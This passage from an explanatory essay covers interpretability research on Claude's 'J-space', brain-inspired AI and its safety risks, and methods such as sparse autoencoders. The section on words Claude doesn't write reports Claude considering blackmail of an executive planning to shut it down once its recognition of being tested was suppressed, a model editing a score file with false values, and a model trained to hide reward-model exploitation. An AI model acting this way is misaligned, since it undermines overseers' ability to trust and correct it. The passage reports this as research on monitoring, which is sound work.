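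Dehaene and Naccache were less sure about capacity. Gurnee and colleagues had estimated that about 25 directions are active at once, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that several directions often represent one idea, and further tests supported this. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two within a single layer. When it read a list of 80 words from one category, nearly all of them were present after the first few, including words it had not yet read. The J-space seemed to hold the category rather than 80 separate items. When a list switched from animals to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals.

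They also wanted evidence of ignition, and suggested presenting something at gradually increasing strength. Gurnee and colleagues completed sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' names, made by mixing the lists of numbers that represent the names before the first layer. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, they stayed close to those for one country or the other, and switched abruptly when the proportions passed a threshold.

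This is evidence for sudden entry, but it doesn't strongly favour a workspace. The whole activation switched, not only its J-space part, although the J-space became sharp slightly earlier. A network that has to choose between two readings of a word might well do this without a shared store. Ignition in the brain also involves competition for a limited resource, but Claude's arithmetic got only moderately worse when it had to hold a concept in mind at the same time.

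Two further tests came from psychologists' methods for telling conscious from unconscious processing.

- *Bridging a gap.* People and animals can learn that one event predicts another without awareness if the two overlap, but seem to need conscious access if a second or two separates them. For Claude, the researchers used word sequences in which the first word determined the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the prediction when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent.
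- *Avoiding the obvious.* Claude read about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the workspace layers hardly affected its ability to name the country. But when Claude was supposed to avoid the country, it now named it about five times as often. Claude seems to need that early representation to hold back the obvious answer.

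The second result is interesting because the J-lens is used to find things that Claude is disposed to say, but in this case one of them helps Claude avoid saying it.

Dehaene and Naccache also list what Claude lacks. The brain keeps information in the workspace by passing signals round in loops, whereas activity in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token. The transformer's successive layers may partly make up for this, as may the text it writes and then takes as input. But without new input or output, it has no internal activity. Claude also has no specialised workspace cells, no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Gurnee and colleagues add that they have not found the separate specialist processes that Baars's theory starts from. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

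### Whether the claim could have failed

The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel, in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), argues that the theory Gurnee and colleagues use can't be falsified. Researchers usually test a theory of conscious access by comparing its predictions with what people report. But the J-lens measures what Claude is disposed to report, so the prediction and the evidence come from the same source and can't conflict. Hoel calls this "strict dependency". He adds that the simpler logit lens captures much of the same structure, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and takes this as a sign that they have measured little besides reportability.

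He is right about reportability itself. Gurnee and colleagues concede that some link between the J-lens and Claude's reports was built in. They answer that the other properties were not, and they tested for those with experiments that could have gone against them. In reasoning problems, for example, they separately swapped the parts of an intermediate concept inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and swapping the outside part did so in 28%. The second figure fell to 6% when they also prevented the outside part from altering the J-space at later layers. If Claude reasoned mainly with representations that it couldn't report, swapping the outside part should have worked more often.

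Hoel doubts that this is a real test because he can't see how a model could report something without involving its internal reasoning. But a model's report can differ from the reasoning it used. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method and described another.

Hoel's objection seems too strong in another way. If a theory is unscientific whenever it says two things are identical, then the claim that water is H₂O is unscientific too. Nobody can find water that isn't H₂O, but chemists could have found that H₂O lacked the properties of water. In the same way, the J-space could have lacked the properties of a workspace.

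He has a better case about where the workspace ends. In the last few layers, the J-lens mostly shows the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call these layers "motor" and exclude them, but admit that they drew the line after seeing the results and have no principled definition of the difference. They also defined a workspace by five functional properties: report, control on request, use in reasoning, flexible use and selectivity. They did not include loops or separate specialists, so the absence of these could not count against the claim. A neuroscientist who considers loops essential could accept every experimental result and still deny that Claude has a global workspace.

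### Open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can examine Sonnet 4.5 in this way, because its parameters are not public. The company has released code for the J-lens, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announces an online demonstration that applies it to open models.

Outside results so far are mixed. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the inner workings of language models, repeated some of the experiments on an open model. Anthropic's collection *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which includes his comments, describes this as an independent replication of some of the findings.

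Hoel discusses a less favourable analysis by someone at the AI company Prime Intellect. In Sonnet 4.5, the relations among J-lens directions divide the layers into three blocks, and the long middle one is the workspace. The analyst looked for these blocks in a range of open models and found no such sharp division. Hoel argues that many of those models behave much like Claude without the sharp structure, which undermines any prediction that Claude is conscious because it has a global workspace. He warns that the analysis is early and not an exact replication. Gurnee and colleagues had already noted that the boundaries are more gradual in some models, and that their choice of layers exaggerated the sharpness.

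Blurred boundaries between the three blocks would count against the idea of a distinct space that contents enter at a particular depth. They wouldn't refute the experiments that swapped concepts, which don't require clear boundaries. Repeating the tests on Spanish and line breaks across many open models would help, since those tests separate a workspace from a mere collection of influential words.

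### What neuroscience contributed

An AI researcher who commented on Hoel's essay called the paper a standard interpretability result with neuroscience language added. In this view, Claude stores intermediate results in a small set of readable directions that many parts of the network reuse. Any network that has to chain steps efficiently should do the same, so the workspace theory makes no additional predictions.

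Some of the individual findings were not new. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, points out that Anthropic had already traced hidden reasoning steps, planned rhymes and computations shared between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Every result in the new paper can also be described without mentioning the brain.

But global workspace theory suggested two experiments and predicted roughly how they would turn out. The first tested whether Claude can count characters without the J-space and then bring the count into it on request. The second put distracting words between "violin" and "river". Efficiency alone gives little reason to try the first experiment and even less to try the second. The brain theory did less for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, whose labels for its two modules failed to predict their functions.

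The account also led to a way of changing Claude's behaviour. If Claude reasons with representations of things it could say, training it to say different things when interrupted should change how it acts when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks and trained it to write reflections based on ethical principles. They then tested it, without interruptions, on 27 cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. On a scale from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real, the average fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection brought it back to 0.22, so the training seems to have worked largely through the J-space. This result does well on the test of intended change, although the prediction comes from the link between speech and reasoning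 and doesn't depend on anything specific to brains.

The theory explains much less about how Claude computes the contents of the J-space. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. These intermediate results don't show how the network adds 4 to 17 or doubles 21. Gurnee and colleagues also haven't found the mechanism by which a representation enters the J-space.

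More than 90% of the variance in Claude's activations lies outside the J-space. The small part inside has most of the effect on reports and multi-step reasoning, so variance doesn't measure importance. But the rest of the network parses the text, recalls simple facts and produces fluent sentences, and the theory explains little about how, beyond calling these processes automatic. When the researchers broke activations down with sparse autoencoders, only a small fraction of the features lined up with the J-space, and many of the others dealt with grammar and bookkeeping.

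### Words that Claude doesn't write

Anthropic also uses the J-lens to look for misbehaviour that a model's text doesn't reveal. In one staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before Claude wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its good behaviour partly depended on recognising the test, though in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

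In another case, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that recorded the score. "Manipulation" appeared in the J-space as it typed the false values. The researchers also examined a model that colleagues had trained to exploit biases in the system that rated its answers, and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without that training. The logit lens did not show either word.

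These readings need interpretation. The J-lens covers only single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black", and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Some readings make no sense to the researchers. "Manipulation" could in principle describe what Claude was doing or what it had noticed about the situation.

Processing outside the J-space is the larger problem for monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become as automatic as continuing a Spanish passage if training reinforces it often enough, and the J-lens might then show nothing unusual. They recommend using the J-lens to flag conversations for people to examine, but don't claim it would catch every plan a model might carry out.

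## Proposals to copy the brain's design

Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished network with a theory of the brain. Other researchers would rather start from the brain and copy its design. The most complete copy would be a whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces one person's brain closely enough to think as that person does. Nobody can make one today. Much of the debate over whether to try is about what researchers might build along the way.

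### Bostrom's worry about half-finished copies

Emulating a brain would not require a theory of intelligence. In principle, a laboratory could scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scans into a model of its cells and connections, and run the model on a large computer. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that work on emulation might first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying any particular brain.

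1. To emulate a brain, researchers have to learn a good deal about how its parts compute.
2. Engineers can use what they learn long before anyone completes an emulation, because an AI doesn't have to be an accurate copy of anything. It only has to work.
3. A serious push for emulation will therefore probably produce neuromorphic AI first.
4. Neuromorphic AI would be harder to make safe than either alternative. It would be messier than an AI designed from scratch, and it would lack the compassion that a faithful emulation might inherit.
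5. So a push for emulation could make things worse, even if emulations themselves would be fairly safe.

Bostrom stated the third premise more bluntly in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article in The Conversation. He expected emulation efforts to "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a distorted, roughly human mind.

As an invented example, suppose the risk of disaster is 10% with emulations, 30% with AI designed from scratch and 50% with neuromorphic AI. If nobody pushes for emulation, AI designed from scratch arrives first and the risk is 30%. If people do push for it and have a 40% chance of completing an emulation before neuromorphic AI appears, the risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50%, or 34%. With these three risks, pushing for emulation reduces the overall risk only if that chance is above 50%.

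Bostrom also doubted that emulations would be as safe as they sound. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he accepted that people could predict an emulated human better than an unfamiliar AI, but not once someone had modified the emulation. A copy might also be able to do paid work before it was accurate enough to keep the original's values, and even an accurate copy could be unsafe because people are often not very nice.

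The second premise seems hard to deny, since convolutional networks took an idea from the visual system and worked well even though nobody could fully explain vision. The fourth premise is more doubtful because it compares neuromorphic AI with an AI carefully designed to be understood.

### Building a mind by accident

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had already warned about building AI without understanding it. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), he listed five plans for doing so, including filling a computer with common-sense facts until intelligence emerged and duplicating the human brain part by part from scans. He granted that the brain-scanning plan would work with enough time and resources, but objected that the builders would have no grounds for predicting a good outcome.

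In a draft chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) compares building an AI to building a bridge. Engineers can't always work out whether an arbitrary structure will hold 30 tons, so they choose a design simple enough to calculate, add a safety margin, and promise only that this one bridge will hold. An AI that arose through an "accretion of working algorithms" would be more like the arbitrary structure. Yudkowsky adds that ignorance is dangerous when the builders wrongly believe the system will be friendly, but isn't deadly in itself if they know they are ignorant.

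A brain-inspired design makes this mistake easier to make, because people may assume that a machine built like a person will care about what people care about. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model worked, but a theory of the brain led its designers to explain it wrongly, in this case without harm.

In the comments on the 2008 post, the economist Robin Hanson replied that some systems are just a mass of details, with no powerful insight to find. Yudkowsky answered that whether a compact explanation exists is a separate question from whether people will find it in reasonable time. Neither argument makes an unexplained system safer. Lillicrap and Kording later suspected much the same as Hanson about networks that deal with the everyday world.

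The 2006 draft also compares early faith in neural networks to alchemy. The comparison now looks wrong in one way, since networks trained by backpropagation turned out to be extremely capable. But their capability strengthens his warning, because the people who trained them still can't explain most of what the networks learned.

### A part that learns and a part that wants

Bostrom left open which pieces of the brain people might copy first. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, answers this in detail for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost anything a capable person can. He divides the brain into two parts.

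- The *learning subsystem* makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex and the cerebellum. On Byrnes's account it starts life with nothing useful stored in it and learns everything from experience, like a network that starts from random parameters.
- The *steering subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Evolution built its circuits, and they supply drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity.

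For example, when a toddler eats a biscuit, a circuit in the steering subsystem responds to the sugar and sends a reward. The toddler's genes don't refer to tins or chairs, so the learning subsystem has to learn that biscuits come from a tin, that the tin is on a shelf, and that a chair makes the shelf reachable.

Byrnes thinks engineers could copy the learning subsystem without knowing what any adult's brain has learned. They would need only its learning rules, which may be fairly simple, since much the same kind of cortex learns to handle sight, speech and chess. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, he says that understanding the brain well enough to build something like it is dramatically easier than understanding the brain. He compares the easier task to knowing how to train a convolutional network, which people can do without being able to explain how the trained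 network works.

The steering subsystem is poorly suited to this shortcut because it consists of many separate circuits that evolution added for particular purposes. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* connects Byrnes's picture with an earlier proposal that evolution gave the brain many highly specific cost functions, each training a different part of the cortex. If that proposal is right, no single equation will summarise what people want.

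Social drives are especially hard to explain. A circuit for sugar can connect to the tongue, but a circuit for sympathy has to respond when a friend is sad. The idea of that friend exists only in the learning subsystem, in a pattern that differs between brains, so the genes can't specify where to find it. Byrnes suspects that innate circuits start from crude cues, such as a human voice or a face, and use them to train predictors that later respond to thoughts about people. In posts from late 2025, he proposed two drives that might work this way. One rewards a person when somebody they care about seems happy, and the other when people seem to approve of them. He doesn't claim to have the full circuit for either.

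An engineer who copied only the learning subsystem would have to supply the drives. For AlphaZero this was easy, because the rules of chess define a win. Nobody knows how to write a reward that would make a capable learner care about people, and a learner rewarded for something that resembles kindness may find ways to get the reward without being kind. Byrnes wants researchers to study human drives before they work out the brain's learning rules, because knowing the rules alone would help people build a powerful system but not choose its aims.

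Byrnes doesn't assume that the finished AGI should have human drives. Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, an interview from April 2025, covers both a controlled AGI, whose designers try to fix its goals, and an AGI with social instincts. Either would need a reward function, and Byrnes considers designing the right one an unsolved problem in both cases. The same month, he criticised an essay in which David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed training AI on its own experience, with rewards drawn from measurements of the world and feedback from users. He argued that they had not shown how such rewards would produce an AI with decent motives. In the revised series announced in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2026), he still treats reward design as central and denies that recent progress with language models has removed the problem.

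He divides the brain more cleanly than the evidence supports. Neuroscientists disagree about how much structure the cortex has before any learning. They also disagree about what dopamine signals, which matters for any theory that depends on reward. But his recommendation depends only on the weaker claim that engineers could copy the learning rules before anyone understands the drives. Reinforcement learning already works roughly this way, since its learning rules are public but designers still struggle to specify what they want the system to do.

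### A fly brain in a computer

People can use animals much smaller than humans to test whether a copied brain works before anyone explains how it works. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a wiring diagram of the fruit fly's central brain into a simulation. The diagram contains more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the connections between neurons.

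Each simulated neuron follows the same simple rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting level, I is the input from other neurons, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. Suppose the threshold is 10 units above rest and a neuron loses 20% of its extra voltage at each step. An input of 3 units per step raises the extra voltage to 3, 5.4, 7.3, 8.9 and then 10.1, so the neuron fires on the fifth step. With an input of 1.5, the extra voltage levels off at 7.5 and the neuron never fires.

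Shiu and colleagues set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, and used the chemical each neuron releases to decide whether that neuron excites or inhibits the next one. They had to choose one number themselves, the effect of a single synapse, and did not train the model on any behaviour.

When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to those tastes and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. They then activated neurons in the model's feeding region to see which would make a motor neuron fire, and checked the predictions by using light to activate neurons in live flies. The model also predicted how different tastes interact. When they activated the model's touch-sensing neurons, the activity spread to a small group of neurons already known to control how a fly cleans its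 antennae.

This is strong evidence that a circuit's wiring can reveal a lot about what it does. But the tests covered short paths from sensory input to movement, where wiring should matter most. The simulated neurons stay silent until something activates them, whereas many real ones fire all the time. The model also leaves out learning, electrical connections between cells, and the slower chemical signals that change how a whole circuit responds. It would therefore predict the same behavior for a hungry fly and a well-fed one, which means it lacks much of what a drive does in Byrnes's sense.

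Training can supply some of what the wiring diagram leaves out. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 types of cell in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. They took the connections from the wiring diagram, then found the cells' unknown properties by using deep learning to train the network to detect movement in video. The network's predictions about individual cell types agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The method required knowing that the circuit detects motion, which is the kind of knowledge Marr placed at the computational level.

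*A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) traces how touch-sensitive bristles on the fly's head connect to circuits for aimed grooming, in which the fly cleans the spot that was touched. The improved map gives modellers more to simulate, but it doesn't test whether the 2024 simulation reproduces aimed grooming correctly.

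The fly research supports Bostrom's second premise, because the simulation made useful predictions before anyone had a full theory of the fly's brain. But the simulation also helped people explain the brain. A researcher can switch off any simulated neuron, see what changes, and then try the same in a fly. Here the copy made the explanation easier to find, whereas Bostrom worried that people would use a copy without waiting for an explanation.

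### The worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their wiring in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does, although an open project called OpenWorm has been working on one since 2011.

The map doesn't show how strong each connection is, and it doesn't always show whether a connection excites or inhibits. Most of the worm's neurons vary their signals smoothly instead of firing all-or-nothing pulses, so a threshold rule suits them less well. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses differed from the predictions of a model based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't connected to.

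Shiu and colleagues tested particular responses in the fly, whereas people who call the worm unsolved usually mean the whole animal, including how it moves, learns and changes its behaviour when hungry. Nobody has simulated a fly that fully either, so the work doesn't show that flies are easier to simulate than worms.

The worm is good evidence against a quick route to whole brain emulation, since a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and nobody has mapped its wiring. It is weaker evidence against neuromorphic AI, because an engineer who wants a better learning rule doesn't have to reproduce a whole brain and can fill any gap in the biology with something that works.

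### A chip as a laboratory animal

If people built a working copy of a brain, they could record from every part of it and repeat any experiment. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this on a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip whose variants ran early Apple and Atari computers, treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours, and applied methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

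One method was to disable the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to a brain. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected some games but not others. Each transistor contributes to some basic operation, such as adding two bits, and one game may depend on that operation in a way that another doesn't. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a transistor is specialized for Donkey Kong because disabling it affects only that game.

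Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, as neuroscientists look for cells that respond to particular sights. They found some, but those transistors have no special role in brightness. Other analyses picked up real signals, such as the chip's clock. None of the analyses revealed how the chip is organised: its transistors form logic gates, and the gates form the units that store and add numbers.

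The comparison is somewhat unfair to neuroscience. A chip is a general-purpose machine, and much of what makes Donkey Kong different from Pitfall is in the game's code, so no list of transistors could explain it. Playing a whole game is also a crude behaviour to study. A neuroscientist would normally design simpler tasks that separate one ability from another. Brains differ from chips in other ways too. For example, damage to one cell rarely stops a brain from working.

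The study shows that some common methods can produce tidy results without revealing how a system works, even with perfect data. It doesn't show that brains or trained networks are impossible to understand. The limitation applies to probes and ablation in neural networks, which closely resemble the methods that failed on the chip. It applies less to causal interventions like those of Geiger and colleagues, which test a specific hypothesis. But researchers need a good hypothesis first, and the measurements on the chip did little to suggest one.

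For Bostrom's argument, this means that having access to a copy of the brain doesn't guarantee that we can explain how it works. Anyone who hopes to copy the brain first and understand it later needs a reason to think the second step will succeed.

### Copying selectively

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) examines eight ways neuroscience might help make AI systems safer. It points out that people cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore without constantly getting hurt, and usually understand what a vague request means.

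One proposal is to build detailed models of animals' senses, find out why those senses are hard to fool, and use the answer in AI. An image network, by contrast, may mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. Other proposals are to fine-tune AI on recordings of brain activity and to borrow neuroscientists' methods for studying networks. A fourth is to infer the brain's reward functions from data, which is very close to what Byrnes wants.

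Mineault and colleagues would copy only particular useful properties of the brain, and they prefer approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing what AI can do. They accept that a naive copy would reproduce human faults, such as bias towards one's own group, and that some attempts to replicate neural systems could increase risk. They also think a biologically detailed simulation of a whole brain is probably many years away and would be very inefficient.

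Copying the brain selectively answers part of Bostrom's worry, but it requires people to know which parts of the brain produce the properties they want. Mineault and colleagues admit that this is hard to forecast, and that studying only the brain's goals or algorithms may miss physical details that matter. They suggest working at all of Marr's levels. Their plan therefore depends on the kind of understanding that Yudkowsky thought people were trying to avoid. Engineers who want only a more capable system can skip that work and may well finish sooner.

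A different reply to Bostrom is that the history of AI since 2014 counts, so far, against his third premise as a forecast. Today's most capable systems came from transformers trained on text and then by reward, which draw only loosely on neuroscience, and not from attempts to emulate a brain. Other researchers built powerful AI before any push for emulation could lead to it.

It also changes the comparison in his fourth premise. He ranked neuromorphic AI below an AI whose designers understood it, but people have instead built networks whose contents nobody designed. In the earlier example, if these networks were as risky as neuromorphic AI, both would carry a 50% risk, and any chance of completing an emulation first would lower the total risk. Realistic numbers might give a different result, but the case against brain research looks weaker if people are going to build systems they don't understand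 anyway.

Byrnes doesn't think the success of language models settles which route will lead to AGI. In a talk, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series #1*, he recommended planning for every plausible route and said he thought a brain-like one was very likely. The 2026 announcement argues that language models are not AGI and that benchmarks obscure their weakness at carrying out long plans without help. Relying on that weakness is risky, because language agents are quickly getting better at carrying out such plans. But Byrnes's advice about what to study first doesn't depend heavily on his forecast. If he is wrong about the route, research on how the hypothalamus gives rise to sympathy will have cost little and probably won't have made AI much more powerful. If he is right, engineers may have the brain's learning rules before anyone knows what a system that uses them should be rewarded for.

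## Whether interpretability can keep pace with capability

Language models raise a timing problem much like the one Byrnes sees in brain-like AI, because developers release new models before researchers have explained the old ones. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a test that reliably finds faults such as a tendency to deceive. The test might therefore not be ready until 2035, years after the systems that most need it have arrived.

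Amodei thought interpretability could help even if it didn't fully keep pace with capability, since each advance lets people find more of a model's problems. He wanted more researchers to join the field, and he wanted export controls on chips to give democracies an extra year or two to work on interpretability. He set Anthropic a nearer goal of interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

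*When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) describes a June 2026 *Science* editorial in which Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL argue that people have less and less time to keep AI intelligible, and may come to depend on systems they can neither understand nor guide. Horvitz and West also expect understanding to become lopsided, because a system trained to hold someone's attention may learn which fears and needs drive that person's choices while its own workings get harder to follow.

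Pettersen suggests a more modest standard than a full scan. It is enough for people to be able to find out what a system optimises, what information is unavailable to it and who is responsible for the harm it does, even if nobody can follow every parameter. Someone refused a loan needs to know much less about the system than a researcher looking for signs of deception.

### The 2027 target

In the latest version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of dated goals updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of how it checks that its models behave as intended. All its recent system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, included evidence from interpretability. In an experiment described in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the model misbehaved somewhat more often after researchers suppressed its internal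 representations of being in a test.

Using a tool in every report does not show that it catches most problems. Measuring the share of a model's faults that a method catches requires knowing how many faults there are, and Anthropic gives no estimate. In the same update, the company retired its alignment goal in its current form while it considers which goals would help most. None of the remaining dated goals is about interpretability. Anthropic may still be working towards the 2027 target, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has been met.

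The company also considers it plausible that its AI could automate or greatly speed up the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. If so, the systems Amodei worried about could arrive in the same year as the target.

### Splitting activations into features

When Amodei and his colleagues began studying language models in 2021, most of the neurons they examined seemed to respond to unrelated words. The usual explanation, set out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is superposition. The network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different direction in the activations for each one, nearly at right angles to the others, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

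A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model.

1. *Encode.* It turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths, a₁, a₂ and so on, none of them negative.
2. *Decode.* Each feature has a direction. The autoencoder multiplies every direction by its strength and adds the results to get x̂, its reconstruction of x.
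3. *Score.* Training reduces a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the feature strengths, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features: "sport" at (1, 0), "money" at (0, 1) and "betting" at (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly as 1.2 of "sport" plus 1.6 of "money", or as 2 of "betting". With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.28 for the first reconstruction and 0.20 for the second, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also introduces a small error. Lowering the strength of "betting" from 2 to 1.95 reduces the loss to 0.1975, so the strength the autoencoder gives the concept is slightly too low.

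Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature and label it, or have a language model do this. According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would make the 30 million about 3% of the total. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which shows that at least some features affect behaviour. But the training loss measures only how briefly and accurately the features describe the activations, not whether the model uses them. This may be why removing the top features from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model did no more harm than removing random ones.

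### Tracing a single answer

Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs to show how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't show. They used one to find the two parallel processes by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Amodei's example is a simpler question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

1. *Substitute.* Researchers train a more readable replacement for some of the model's layers. It also uses sparse features, but it learns to reproduce what a layer does to its input.
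2. *Run.* They give the question to this replacement model and add a correction wherever its results differ from the real model's. The active features include "Dallas", "capital" and "Texas".
3. *Connect.* They calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. If "Texas" has a strength of 3 and its connection to "Austin" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5.
4. *Simplify.* They discard weak connections and group similar features by hand.
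5. *Check.* They change a feature in the real model. When they replaced "Texas" with "California", the answer became Sacramento.

The last step is a causal intervention, so a good graph does well on all three tests of understanding for the prompt it describes. In March 2025, however, the researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, though these are sometimes what needs explaining.

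Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, which are groups of connected features. If it contained one million and each took three hours to study, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 1,500 years. Researchers would have to automate the work or be very selective about which circuits they study.

### Training a network to be readable

Training a network to be readable might be easier than simplifying it afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers while forcing nearly all their parameters to be zero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others.

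One task was to end a piece of text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. Gao and colleagues could follow the whole procedure. Two neurons early in the network detect the quotation mark and determine its kind, and a later attention step copies that information to the end of the text. These few parts were necessary for the task and could do it alone.

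Gao and colleagues estimated that a sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one with the same ability. No company is likely to use that much computing for its main product while competitors don't. Sparse networks may be more useful as simplified models of particular skills, if researchers can show that ordinary networks perform those skills in the same way.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

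Nick Cammarata, who helped establish the view that most neurons are a jumble, now thinks the field misread its evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, he argues that researchers can study neurons without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

The best-known jumbled neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image network, and fires for cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The exceptions matter as much as the matches because an explanation that fitted every picture couldn't predict which ones would make the neuron fire.

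He attributes much of the confusion to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first responds to one thing and then comes to respond to related things as well. One language neuron responds to "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself". The last looks unrelated to the first unless someone knows the step between them. He says InceptionV1 also had design faults. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after later improvements to the design, with no change in its size or training data.

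In 2023 Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. He now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% have one main meaning. In a newer and larger model, Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main function, roughly 7% had two, and 2–4% remained unexplained, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

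A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise from 1.7% to 90%, but a change in the standard could explain some of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, warns in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. If "do it yourself" and "iy" count as the same job, a generous reader could connect many other things.

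A description of a neuron can be tested by whether it predicts what the neuron does on new text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues, 2026) evaluates descriptions with tests that include *detection* (recognising which texts will activate the neuron), *simulation* (predicting how strongly it will fire) and *input synthesis* (writing a text that activates it). The paper concludes that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do. It also compares neurons with random directions in the activations, which is an important control because a clever enough reader can find a theme in almost anything.

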